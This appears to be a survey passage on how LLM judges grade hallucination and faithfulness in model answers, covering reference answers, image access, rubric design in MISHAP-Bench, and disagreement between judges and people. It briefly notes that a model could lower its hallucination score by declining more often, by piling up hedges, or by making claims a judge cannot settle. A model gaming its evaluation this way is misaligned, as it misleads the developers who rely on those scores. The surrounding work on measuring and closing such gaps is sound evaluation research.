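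Including the reference answer in the evidence also makes the faithfulness score easier to interpret. The evidence then supports the main claim of every correct answer, so if a correct answer fails on faithfulness, the model must have added an unsupported claim.

The reference answer usually can't settle whether those additions are correct, as in the example of the man, woman and two children. It can also be wrong. Amirloo and colleagues looked at answers that had lost points on POPE, a test that asks whether a given object is in a picture. They found the official answer incorrect or disputable in about 20% of these cases. Some disputes were about definitions, such as whether a truck counts as a car. If the caption and the reference answer conflict, a person should check the item before the grader uses either.

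### Letting the image decide

Giving the judge the image deals with missing details more directly. Amirloo and colleagues made a version of MMHal-Bench in which GPT-4o sees the photograph along with the original texts and follows the same instructions. They gave LLaVA-1.6-7B extra training based on a larger model's rankings of its responses. After this training, the model's score fell from 2.95 to 2.88 with the text-only judge but rose from 2.75 to 2.94 with the judge that saw the image. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so such small differences could be noise, and the two versions also used different judge models. Still, a developer's conclusion about whether the training helped would have depended on which judge they used.

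*ClaimDiff-RL* combines text and image more deliberately. It is mainly a method for training models to write captions, but it includes a test on 160 images with human-written captions. In this test, the judge uses the human caption only to find where to look for differences, and uses the image to decide whether each claim is true.

To test whether the human caption helped, the researchers had two judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, grade 480 captions from three models, once with the human captions and once without. They used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the judges' counts of hallucinations and of missing facts in each caption. The correlation is 1 if both judges put the captions in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

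| What the judges counted | Correlation with the human caption | Correlation without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.537 | 0.377 |
| Missing facts | 0.334 | 0.284 |

The human caption probably increased agreement by giving both judges the same details to check. It also led to more reported errors. For one model, Gemini found hallucinations in 111 of 160 captions when it had the human caption and in 77 when it didn't. Three experts checked about 300 of the errors Gemini reported with human captions and judged 87% correct, which suggests most of the extra ones were real. But the experts checked only errors Gemini had reported, so the 87% doesn't show how many it missed.

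The comparison is flawed because the two sets of instructions differ in more than the human caption. Without the human caption, the judge has to split the model's caption into claims and write its own checklist of important facts, which may explain some of the drop in agreement. Higher agreement also doesn't guarantee better verdicts, since two judges given the same incomplete caption may overlook the same details. *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges that a judge is less likely to check what the human caption leaves out.

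The judges agreed less on missing facts than on unsupported claims, even when both had the same human caption. According to the paper, this is because unsupported claims are easier to verify than omissions. A judge can verify a claim by looking for one thing in the image, but to count omissions it has to decide which facts matter and how to separate them. If a caption leaves out the woman's red apron, one judge may count one missing fact and another may count two, the apron and its colour.

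The judges also agreed less about better captions. With the human caption, the correlation for hallucinations was 0.651 on the researchers' starting model, but about 0.45 on each of the two versions they trained further. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors were subtler. If the better models' captions also varied less in their number of errors, that alone would lower the correlation.

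### How well judges read images

A judge that can see the image can still misread it. *AlignBench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models notice errors in captions when they can see the image. The researchers collected about 89,000 sentences, most from captions by six models and the rest from the prompts for two image generators. Five crowd workers labelled each sentence, and the researchers reviewed the results.

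Each tested model saw an image and one sentence, and rated how well they matched on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers computed AUROC as a percentage, so random guessing scores 50.

| Judge | LLaVA-1.6's captions | GPT-4o's captions | Llama-4 109B's captions | Average over all eight sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 72.3 | 78.4 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.2 | 69.7 | 73.0 | 77.2 |
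| Llama-4 400B | 80.9 | 71.9 | 64.7 | 76.2 |
| Llama-4 109B | 78.6 | 67.5 | 59.9 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | 72.6 | 58.2 | 63.8 | 66.1 |

GPT-5 was the best judge, but it still rated an incorrect sentence above a correct one almost a fifth of the time. All five judges were worse at detecting errors in GPT-4o's captions than in LLaVA's. Stronger models tend to make subtler mistakes, so a judge that works well on today's models may work less well on later ones. Mistakes about numbers and about which way something faces were especially hard to catch.

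Judges also tended to accept their own mistakes. Llama-4 109B scored 3.6 points below GPT-5 mini on LLaVA's captions and 13.1 points below on its own captions. A grader should therefore avoid using a model to judge its own answers. Saito and colleagues found another bias in GPT-4o and Llama-4, which gave higher ratings to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not they were correct, even though neither model had information about where the sentences came from in the caption. They suggest that judges favour the general overviews that captions often start with.

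Saito and colleagues didn't give the judges human captions to compare with, so their results can't show whether judges do better seeing an image than reading about it. The results do show that a judge with only the image makes many mistakes. Newer models probably make fewer, but the researchers left out sentences that people couldn't settle from the image, which graders in practice also have to handle.

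An experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that scoring responses with both the image and captions may work better than using the image alone. They trained LLaVA using scores from a model that saw the image, and in one version this scoring model also read human captions or other notes about the image. LLaVA reached 2.1 on MMHal-Bench when the scoring model had the added text and 1.8 when it did not. The version with the added text also penalized long responses and wrong choices, so the text may not explain all of the improvement.

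### When the reference answer should decide

*FREAK* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach to *ClaimDiff-RL* and had its judge give the text priority over the image. The benchmark has 1,786 realistic pictures, each with a detail that contradicts common sense, such as a traffic light with red at the bottom and green at the top. A model that relies on what traffic lights normally look like will get that one wrong. The best models answered about 45% of the questions correctly, while undergraduates answered 87%.

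GPT-5 mini grades the answers to the 799 free-form questions. It receives the image, the correct answer and a typical wrong answer based on common sense. The instructions require it to decide from the two supplied answers, not from its own interpretation of the image. Yin and colleagues explain that GPT-5 mini sometimes misinterprets these images too. If it relied on its own interpretation, it might reject a correct answer for the same reason that other models get the question wrong.

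The judge sorts responses into correct answers, common-sense errors and other errors. Across 13 models, with samples of 100 to 114 responses each, its verdicts matched people's 91% of the time on average. Agreement rose to 95% when the researchers combined the two kinds of error. These figures support the grading method as a whole, but they don't show how much the instruction to disregard the image contributed.

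The two approaches suit different tasks. *FREAK*'s questions are narrow and people have checked the answers, so the reference answer should be enough to judge whether a response is correct. But if a model correctly says that the red light is at the bottom and invents a cyclist beside it, the judge can't detect the invention from *FREAK*'s supplied answers. *ClaimDiff-RL* grades long descriptions full of details that no reference covers, so those details have to be checked against the image. A grader can use both approaches by reporting two scores, one for correctness against the reference answer and one for whether any additions are faithful to the image.

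### What an outside search can settle

An outside search could also mislead a grader about the traffic light, because the results would confirm that red goes at the top, which is false of this picture. A search is more useful for background facts that a picture can't show.

In an example from Sun and colleagues, a photograph shows a sign that welcomes visitors to Houston. A model says this is the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport. A search can confirm that Houston has an airport of that name, but not that the photograph was taken there. A grader that uses search should therefore separate claims about the world from claims about the picture, and use search only to check claims about the world.

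### Longer captions, fewer items or a third verdict

Many graders have to work from text alone because their judge can't process the source or because a judge that can would be too expensive to run. They can use other methods to reduce the errors that an incomplete caption causes.

One option is to use longer captions. These take people time to write and still leave things out, as PROVE's results without the image check showed. A model can write long captions cheaply, but it will make mistakes. In *AlignBench*, GPT-4o wrote the most accurate captions of the six models, yet 8% of its sentences were wrong. At more than six sentences per caption, that is about one wrong sentence for every two captions. A grader that used those captions as evidence would penalize models for correctly describing details that GPT-4o got wrong, and would probably favour models that shared its mistakes.

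Another option is to drop items whose captions contain too little detail, such as the drum recordings in MISHAP-Bench that have only metadata. This makes the benchmark smaller and skews it toward sources that are easier to describe. A model that invents details mainly about unusual sounds or cluttered scenes will then get a better faithfulness score than it should. The benchmark's makers can still grade the dropped items for correctness, which needs only the reference answer, but then the correctness and faithfulness scores cover different questions.

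The judge can also use a third verdict, "cannot be settled". Annotators for *AlignBench* used one for objects too small to recognize and for claims about things like smell or wind. The third verdict avoids wrong penalties but lets some invented details go unpunished, and the score depends on how the grader treats unsettled claims. If the evidence supports six of an answer's ten claims, contradicts one and doesn't settle three, the share of supported claims is 60% when the grader counts the unsettled ones in the total and about 86% when it leaves them out.

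| Treatment of unsettled claims | Share of claims counted as hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Count them as sound, as *ClaimDiff-RL* does | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| Leave them out, as *AlignBench* does | 1 of 7, or 14% |
| Count them as hallucinated | 4 of 10, or 40% |

A report of one of these rates should include how many claims the judge couldn't settle. Otherwise a model could improve its score by making more claims that the judge can't settle. Vague wording poses a similar problem in training, and *ClaimDiff-RL* lowers a model's reward for using too many phrases like "possibly" or "might be". Without this penalty, the trained model used 1.75 such phrases per 100 words instead of 0.89.

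The third verdict can also reduce the number of claims that have to be checked against the image. The grader can check every claim against the caption and reference answer first, then send only the unsettled ones to a person or a judge that can see the image. If nobody has checked the captions for mistakes, it should send the contradicted claims too.

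## Writing the judge's instructions

Besides evidence, a judge needs rules for grading responses that do more than state facts. A model may decline to answer, guess, object to the question, or give a figure and then retract it. If the instructions don't cover these cases, the judge has to make up its own rules. MISHAP-Bench, the audio benchmark whose judge reads descriptions of clips, is a useful example because its questions lead to all of these responses, and Soi and colleagues publish the instructions they wrote to handle them.

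### Questions designed to mislead

The benchmark has 1,000 clips each of music, sound and speech. A model wrote four questions for every clip, 12,000 in total. Half are context questions about what is in the clip, and half are knowledge questions about related topics that require outside facts. Each question uses one of seven strategies to lead a model to make something up.

| Strategy | Type | Example |
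|---|---|---|
| Contradicted premise | Context | Asks how many drum-kit hits there are, when the percussive sounds come from a guitar |
| Absent premise | Context | Asks how many times a cat meows, when the clip contains only a doorbell |
| False negation | Context | Claims that a speaker never names William, when the speaker does |
| Niche specifics | Knowledge | Asks for the exact date of the atomic strike after Hiroshima |
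| Unknowable provenance | Knowledge | Asks who recorded a clip of shattering glass, and with which microphone |
| False authority | Knowledge | Cites the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas", which doesn't exist |
| False premise | Knowledge | Describes Alberta as a US state |

The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, receives the question, the model's response, the description of the clip and a rubric for that question. It returns one of two verdicts, grounded or hallucinated. For knowledge questions, it can also search the web.

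### Why a rubric replaced the reference answer

Suppose the reference answer to the question about the cat were "there is no cat". A model might reply "I only hear a doorbell" or "I can't make out any meowing". Neither reply invents anything, but a judge that compares their meaning with the reference could reject both. Soi and colleagues argue that no single reference answer can cover every acceptable response to an open question, since a model may answer directly, correct a false premise or admit that it lacks evidence.

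They therefore gave each question a rubric of the form "Hallucinated if ... Grounded if ...". For the cat, it might read: "Hallucinated if the response counts meows or describes a cat. Grounded if it says that there is no cat, or that it can't hear one." The language model MiniMax M3 drafted each rubric from the question, its strategy and the description.

Seven graduate researchers then labelled 1,000 responses, checking every claim in each. They had to flag unsupported details even if the main answer was right. Soi and colleagues ran the judge on the same responses and studied the cases where it disagreed with the human labels, looking for rubrics that rejected sound responses or accepted invented details.

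In one example, a clip of solo piano comes with a question about which violin technique the player uses. A rubric that requires responses to explicitly correct the question's false premise would fail the response "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip." If a person had labelled that response grounded, the rubric would also need to accept admissions of uncertainty, while still forbidding invented details about a violin.

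The researchers revised the general formulation instead of just fixing individual rubrics, then regenerated the rubrics and measured agreement again. This way, what they learned from one labelled response could improve the rubrics for thousands of unlabelled questions. They revised the judge's prompts in the same way.

A rubric like this passes a refusal as readily as a correct answer, so a grader that reports both scores still needs the reference answer to judge correctness.

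### Rulings on refusals, guesses and corrections

The prompt for knowledge questions tells the judge to decide only whether the response invented knowledge about the world, and to ignore how well it answered the question. The table shows how the prompt's rules apply to some hypothetical replies.

| Question | Reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Which microphone recorded this breaking glass? | "The clip can't tell me that." | Grounded |
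| | "Probably a condenser microphone." | Grounded |
| | "A Neumann U87." | Hallucinated |
| | "A Neumann U87. Actually, I can't know that." | Grounded |
| | "I can't tell what recorded this gunshot." | Grounded |
| What is the peak frequency of this crash? | "Approximately 4,200 Hz." | Hallucinated |
| What does the Mridangam Rhythm Atlas say about this stroke? | "I can't check, but the Atlas mostly covers temple music." | Hallucinated |
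| What is the capital of the US state of Alberta? | "Edmonton." | Grounded |
| | "Alberta is a Canadian province, created in 1912." | Grounded |

A response passes if it refuses and then stops. The reply about the Atlas fails, despite its disclaimer, because it then describes the contents of a source that doesn't exist. This rule overrides all the others in the prompt.

Because refusals pass, a model can lower its hallucination rate by declining more often. Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 3.7 Flash have almost the same rate on knowledge questions (23.9% and 24.4%). But Qwen hallucinated on only 1.4% of the questions about unknowable provenance, compared with 34.2% for Gemini, and on 54.6% of those with false premises, compared with 25.8% for Gemini. For sound and speech clips, Qwen declined about three quarters of the knowledge questions. The judge's verdict alone doesn't show how often a model declines,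 so the prompt also has the judge record whether the response abstained, asserted an answer or endorsed the false premise.

A guess passes if the model labels it as one and nobody could do better than guess, as with the microphone. A wrong answer to a question that has a known answer fails even if the model labels it as a guess. So does a supposed measurement of the recording, such as a peak frequency, because nobody can measure that by listening to a clip. A typical range for that kind of sound is fine if the model presents it as typical. In the photograph of the woman slicing bread, "probably for sandwiches" would pass, but "that's probably a dog on the chair" would fail because the caption says it is a cat.

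The two replies about Alberta are more surprising. "Edmonton" passes because it neither repeats the false premise nor depends on it. The other reply gets the date wrong (Alberta became a province in 1905) but still passes, because the prompt allows a wrong fact in a response that rejects the question's false claim. This conflicts with the benchmark's own definition of a knowledge hallucination, which covers any claim not supported by verifiable facts. The knowledge score therefore measures how often models accept a false premise more than how often they get facts wrong, so this rule is unsuitable for a grader meant to check that every claim is supported.

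The same goes for the rule on mishearing, which lets the reply about a gunshot pass. Under the knowledge prompt, hearing the wrong sound counts as an error of perception, not an invention. That is reasonable in MISHAP-Bench, where separate context questions test whether models make claims that the audio doesn't support. In a benchmark with only one set of questions, the rule would excuse the claim about the dog on the chair.

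If a response withdraws a claim, the judge grades the response's final position. A hedge doesn't count as a withdrawal. This rule is hard to apply after a program has split the answer into claims, because the list may include "it was a Neumann U87" but not the sentence that withdraws it. This is another reason to show the judge the whole answer alongside the claims.

### What improved agreement with people

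Soi and colleagues built up the judge in stages and measured its agreement with the human labels after each one. They started with a basic prompt, then added the rubrics, the labelled examples (three grounded responses and three hallucinated ones), web search and finally the refined prompt. The rubrics produced the largest gain. The examples and the refined prompt also helped, but web search made little difference.

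Search may have had few chances to help. The judge uses it only for the knowledge questions, and the prompt rules it out when a response states provenance that can't be known or describes a source that doesn't exist, because no web page could make either acceptable. The researchers also added search after the rubrics and examples, which may already have been enough for the judge to decide many of the cases. Search could still matter more for questions about niche facts than the overall result suggests.

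The finished judge agreed with people on 90.1% of responses, with a kappa of 0.797. People agreed with each other 4.2 percentage points more often, with a kappa 0.08 higher. Earlier versions of the rubrics, tested in the same way, gave kappas of 0.722 and 0.781, and earlier versions of the judge prompt gave 0.741 and 0.749. Soi and colleagues conclude that the judge isn't overly sensitive to wording. But rewording the rubrics alone reduced disagreements from about 14 per 100 responses with the first version to about 10 with the last, which is a worthwhile improvement.

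Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, also found that it helps to tell a judge what counts as an error. They used 166 answers from RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied texts in which people have marked the errors. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw different combinations of the question, the source text and a list of requirements. Seeing the source accounted for the whole gain in errors found, while the requirements did the most to reduce false positives, by 3.59 per error-free answer. (They chose this breakdown after their planned analysis, which also varied the type of judge, failed to bear out their prediction.)

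More detailed instructions don't always help. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a list of 25 error types for a test of instruction following, the share of errors it caught rose by 7.7 percentage points, but its false-alarm rate rose by 19 points. A simpler instruction worked better on RAGTruth. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint reduced false positives from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge found almost as many errors as before.

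### How far to trust the MISHAP-Bench judge

The judge would probably agree with people less on new responses, because the researchers used the same set of labelled responses to guide the revisions, supply the six examples and measure the result. They also chose the versions of the rubrics and prompt that scored highest on that set.

The human labels weren't fully independent of the rubrics. Annotators could listen to each clip, which the judge can't do, but they also saw the description and the rubric. A mistaken rubric could have misled both the annotators and the judge, so high agreement between them may partly reflect their use of the same rubric.

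Soi and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may miss some audible details. They used a language model to remove clips with uninformative descriptions, such as "Some sounds can be heard", which makes judging easier than if they had kept every clip.

Soi and colleagues also tried the judge on two earlier audio benchmarks, AHa-Bench and HalluAudio, which rely mainly on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and score responses by correctness. They took 1,000 responses to each benchmark from eight models. The benchmarks' own scorers gave much higher hallucination rates than human annotators, while the judge's rates were close to the annotators' rates. The benchmarks' scorers had counted some responses as hallucinations for expressing uncertainty, correcting the question or giving an incomplete answer.

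This is good evidence that correctness scores shouldn't be relabelled as hallucination rates. It is weaker evidence for the judge, because two graders can produce the same rate while flagging different responses. The comparison also somewhat favours the new judge, because the annotators looked for unsupported claims and the original scorers weren't designed to find them.

### Showing the judge labelled answers about the same source

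The MISHAP-Bench prompt uses the same six examples for every case. FaithJudge, the method in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), instead uses examples that match each case. To grade a summary of an article, it first shows the judge other summaries of that article, along with the hallucinations people found in them.

They tested it on FaithBench, which has 75 articles, each summarized by ten different models. Annotators had marked the hallucinated passages and labelled them unwanted, benign or questionable. Benign passages contained information that was missing from the article but supported by general knowledge. When grading a summary, the judge saw the other nine summaries of the same article with their annotations.

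The table compares FaithJudge with the same model, o3-mini-high, without examples. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated answers the judge flags and the share of sound answers it passes. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test set | No examples | Annotated examples |
|---|---|---|
| FaithBench, clear cases only | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| FaithBench, all summaries | 65.2% | 77.6% |
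| RAGTruth, summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| RAGTruth, answers to questions | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| RAGTruth, descriptions of businesses from data | 75.1% | 85.1% |

The 15-point gain in the first row comes from an unusually hard test. FaithBench uses articles chosen because automatic detectors disagreed about their summaries, and this row leaves out the benign and questionable cases. The gains of 4 to 10 points on RAGTruth are probably closer to what a grader could expect elsewhere.

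FaithJudge still missed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and flagged 27 of the 203 sound ones. Adding more examples mostly helped it catch more hallucinations, but slightly increased false positives. Even with the examples, it treated true additions inconsistently, flagging 34 of the 84 benign summaries and passing 50.

The main drawback is that people have to annotate several answers for every source. This is impractical for a one-off evaluation but more reasonable for a fixed benchmark that will be used to test new models for years. For the bread photograph, annotators could mark the dog and the serrated knife in the first few models' answers, and the judge's prompt would include those marks when it graded the next model. But the test on FaithBench used summaries from the same ten models throughout. The old annotations may help less if a newer model makes different kinds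 of mistakes.

### One prompt or two

A grader can produce both scores from a single prompt or from two separate calls. One of the judges in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) uses a single prompt, with a rubric that covers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail. A single prompt is cheaper, but one score may affect the other.

This is called the halo effect in human grading, where a good general impression raises the marks for qualities that a rater should judge separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its language models judge one criterion at a time partly for this reason. Language models don't seem more prone to the effect than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay scoring and found large differences between models. But on the two sets of essays where people and models used the same scoring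 scheme, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested whether judging criteria together changes the verdicts. On medical conversations with up to ten yes-or-no criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them together or separately, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Random variation can't explain this, because repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time. With only two criteria, fewer answers would be affected, but the problem remained on a test with three, where the same model's scores on a five-point scale all matched for 41% of the answers.

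These figures show that the verdicts change, but not which version is better. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions with human preferences. Twelve models judged 2,205 pairs of responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Separate calls made little difference on average when the judges gave no reasons, but lowered every judge's agreement with people's choices when reasons were required. So separating criteria, as is usually advised, may not improve accuracy, at least when the task is to choose the better of two responses.

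Separate calls don't guarantee independent verdicts either. *Multi-Crit* (2025) had 25 multimodal models compare pairs of responses, one criterion at a time. In many pairs, people preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another. On open-ended tasks, even the judge that was best at detecting these conflicts missed all of them in about a third of such pairs, choosing the same response on both criteria each time. The judge that was best at resolving them got both criteria right in only 45% of conflicts. The judges never saw the criteria side by side, so the carry-over between criteria must have come from the responses themselves.

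Correctness and faithfulness are better graded in separate calls, because the faithfulness call needs the caption and rules for claims the caption doesn't mention, guesses and refusals, all of which would clutter the correctness call. Separate calls also let the designer revise one set of instructions without affecting the other score. If two calls are too expensive, the designer can run a sample both ways and see how many verdicts change.

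### Does a correct answer make the judge lenient?

When a judge sees that an answer matches the reference, it might check the rest of the answer less carefully and miss an invented detail. Several studies come close to testing this, but none settles it.

Judges sometimes stop checking once the main point is right. *FACTWASH* (2026) studies notes that AI systems write for their own later use, which can present hearsay as fact. Researchers asked a judge whether each note would mislead a later reader. On one set of real notes, the judge missed 14 of the 20 that a person had flagged, often explaining that the note preserved the "core fact". A larger model missed fewer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a similar bias called "fallacy oversight", where a judge ignores faulty reasoning because the final result is correct. Neither case involves a reference answer that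 confirms the main point.

Judges can avoid the mistake in simple cases. One of Valjakka and colleagues' six test cases was a correct answer with a false detail added. All seven judges handled it properly, but this rules out only the crudest kind of leniency.

In the closest experiment, Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check sentences from news summaries against the original article, with and without a human-written reference summary alongside it. The model was stricter when it had the reference.

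| Evidence | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The reference made the judge harsher. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compared each sentence mainly with the reference, which was easier to check, and flagged anything missing from it. But a good summary can include facts from the article that another good summary leaves out.

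On questions with a single correct answer, adding the reference answer to the supporting text raised balanced accuracy by 0.051. But part of this benefit is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

An answer about a picture combines both situations, because the reference settles the main claim but not most of the other details. If the evidence for faithfulness includes the reference, the judge may therefore treat it as a complete list of permitted facts. The instructions should say that the reference only answers the question, and that the judge must check every other claim against the caption.

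No one has yet tested whether a visible match with the reference makes a judge miss invented details. In a direct test, the judge would check answers that match the reference but contain one known invention, both with and without seeing the reference. A second set of answers would keep the invention but make the main answer wrong. For example, if the dog is invented, "slicing bread while a dog watches" would become "kneading dough while a dog watches". If the judge missed the dog more often when the main answer was correct, and only when it could see the reference, the match would be making it lenient. The judge would have to give a verdict on each claim, because if it gave one verdict on the whole answer, it would reject the second version for the dough whether or not it noticed the dog.

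## How often judges disagree about hallucination

Even judges with the same instructions often disagree about an answer. They seem to disagree more about faithfulness than about correctness. The closest evidence comes from Sousa and colleagues, who had people and a judge score the same answers for both.

### The same answers scored for correctness and faithfulness

Sousa and colleagues had six people and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade 198 answers to questions about the positions of objects in pictures, 22 from each of nine models. Each answer contained reasoning and a final yes or no. Two of the six people scored each answer independently, and the judge scored all of them. Everyone used the same rubric and gave marks from 0 to 1 for the correctness of the answer, the faithfulness of the reasoning, and its completeness, meaning whether it covered the relations needed to reach the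 answer.

The table gives Spearman's rank correlations between the raters.

| | Two people | Judge and one person | Judge and the people's consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Faithfulness | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Completeness | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The judge agreed with a person about faithfulness at least as well as another person did, so its low correlation isn't a sign of a bad judge. The figures in the last column are higher partly because combining two people's marks cancels some of their individual quirks. On average, the judge's mark differed from the consensus by 0.14 for correctness and 0.27 for faithfulness.

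The judge read a scene graph, while the people looked at the picture. This difference can't explain the first column, though, because both people saw the same picture and used the same rubric, and they still agreed much less about faithfulness.

The way the researchers chose the answers may explain some of that gap. They included extra answers that the judge had marked at about 0.5 for faithfulness, which are probably the hardest to mark consistently. A random sample might have shown better agreement on faithfulness. The correlation for correctness is also surprisingly low for yes-or-no questions when the raters can see the right answer. Most of the models' answers were correct, so many marks were probably tied at the top, and a few differences could lower the correlation a lot.

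This benchmark counts reasoning as unfaithful if its mark is 0.5 or lower. By that rule, 45% of GLM-4.1-9B's correct answers had unfaithful reasoning. With a cutoff of 0.4, the figure would have been 0.3%. Nearly all the reasoning counted as unfaithful was therefore borderline, and a slightly more generous judge would have passed it.

Similarly, PROVE's scores tracked people's ratings of helpfulness much better than their ratings of truthfulness.

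### Five judges of the same dental advice

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared five judges with one another in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. They trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students and had each respond to the same 200 written scenarios. The judges had to flag a response if it presented an invented or unsupported claim as fact, or added patient details that weren't in the scenario.

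| Judge | Granite-4.1-8B's responses flagged | Qwen3-8B's responses flagged | Share of the judge's flags that another judge shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 3.5% | 4.5% | 81% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.5% | 14.0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.5% | 19.0% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17.0% | 20.0% | 80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.5% | 39.0% | 68% |

The share of responses flagged ranged from 3.5% to 39%, which reflects differences between the two coaching models as well as between the judges. Even on the same responses, the strictest judge flagged about six times as many as the most lenient judge for one model and almost nine times as many for the other.

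Claude and GPT gave the same verdict on 80.5% of the 400 responses, with a kappa of about 0.47. Combined with the totals in the table, this agreement rate implies that both judges flagged 56 responses, GPT alone flagged 65, Claude alone flagged 13, and neither flagged 266. GPT flagged most of the responses that Claude flagged and an even larger number that Claude passed, so the judges differed mainly in strictness.

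GPT alone raised 39 flags, 29 of them on the Qwen model's responses. No dental expert has graded the responses, so DeShong and colleagues can't tell whether these flags were correct or GPT flagged too much. Either way, the choice of judge affects how the two models compare. By GPT's verdicts, the Qwen model's hallucination rate was 17.5 points higher than the Granite model's, while the other judges found differences of 1 to 3.5 points.

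The same study shows why the choice of statistic matters. Claude's and GPT's marks had a Spearman correlation of 0.58 for correctness and 0.49 for faithfulness, so the correlation was again higher for correctness. But the two judges gave exactly the same mark, on a five-level scale, to only 44% of responses for correctness and to 60% for faithfulness. GPT gave full marks for correctness about half as often as Claude. Such a difference in strictness doesn't lower a rank correlation if the judges put the responses in the same order, but any difference in marks lowers exact agreement.

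Sousa and colleagues saw a similar difference when they had GPT-5.6 repeat the judging on all 899 test answers. Its faithfulness marks correlated with Claude's at 0.74 but were much harsher. GPT-5.6 marked the reasoning behind 59% of Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers as unfaithful, compared with 26% for Claude. The two judges ranked the nine models in roughly the same order (a correlation of 0.88), so a developer could have more confidence in the ranking than in either judge's rate of unfaithful reasoning.

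The two judges also agreed with each other more than Claude agreed with people. Both judges read the same scene graphs, which probably raised their agreement, and the comparison with people used the sample with extra borderline answers.

### Equal rates can hide disagreement

Two checkers can produce almost the same hallucination rate and still disagree about a large share of the claims. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026), a small model running on a laptop wrote research briefs with citations. Two entailment models then classified whether each cited paper supported the claim attached to it. One was a general model, and the other was HHEM, which was made for checking claims against sources.

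Across 9,226 claims, the general model judged 51.2% to be supported and HHEM judged 52.1%. But they gave the same verdict on only 74.9% of the claims and disagreed on about 2,300. The overall rates were similar because the disagreements went both ways in nearly equal numbers. Since each judge marked about half the claims as supported, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.50.

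Many of the claims seem to have been borderline here too. The general model gives each claim a probability, and Chaganti counted a claim as supported if its probability was at least 0.5. For briefs written from the longest extracts of the right papers, the faithfulness score was 69% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 51% with a cutoff of 0.7.

Both checkers supported the main finding that the briefs became more faithful when the model was given more of each paper. The general model's faithfulness scores were virtually the same for briefs that used the right papers and briefs that used whatever a search returned, but HHEM's scores differed by about four points. Neither checker's verdicts have been compared with people's on these briefs, so it's unclear which checker is more accurate.

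### Agreement with other judges and agreement with people

Judges that usually agree with each other may still disagree with people. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 371 questions about remote-sensing images, which show the ground from above. Three judges saw each image, the question, the reference answer, and a model's reasoning and answer. They marked a response as hallucinated if anything in it lacked support in the image.

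The researchers assessed each judge by taking only the responses on which the other two judges agreed and counting how often it gave the same verdict. They also collected human labels for 100 randomly chosen responses.

| Judge | Agreement with the other two judges | Kappa | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.9% | 0.86 | 95% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-max | 90.5% | 0.81 | 75% | 0.50 |
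| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.8% | 0.57 | 67% | 0.32 |

The comparison between judges probably makes them look better than they are, although the paper calls it conservative. It leaves out responses on which the other two judges disagree, and those are likely to be the difficult ones. The paper's figures for each judge against the majority vote include every response. Gemini was outvoted on about 19% of responses, Qwen on 7% and GPT on 5%. Only one of the three judges can be outvoted on a given response, so these figures can be added together, which means all three agreed on only about 69% of responses.

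Qwen looked almost as good as GPT in comparisons with the other judges, but it agreed with people much less often. The sample of 100 is small, though a gap of 20 percentage points is too large to dismiss as chance.

The judges also disagreed about which models hallucinated more. GPT flagged 62% of Claude 3.7's responses and 49% of LLaVA-1.5's, though LLaVA-1.5 is a much weaker model. Gemini flagged 56% of Claude's and 67% of LLaVA's. A single adjustment for strictness could not reconcile these opposite rankings.

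### Industrial agents and city neighbourhoods

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) found only moderate agreement between a judge and a human reviewer on whether AI agents hallucinated during simulated industrial maintenance. The agents retrieve sensor readings, look for faults and draft work orders, and a hallucination at any step counts. The judge and the reviewer each labelled the records of complete tasks, and 224 records had usable labels from both.

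| | Judge: hallucinated | Judge: sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: hallucinated** | 141 | 12 |
| **Person: sound** | 36 | 35 |

The judge and the reviewer agreed on 78.6% of the records, with a kappa of 0.46. The judge flagged 92% of the records that the reviewer considered hallucinated, but also about half of those the reviewer considered sound.

Badave and colleagues describe the human review as blind, but they also say the reviewers' files included the judge's verdict, which reviewers were told to ignore at first. If some reviewers looked at it before deciding, true agreement between reviewers and the judge may be even lower. Each record had only one human reviewer, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed.

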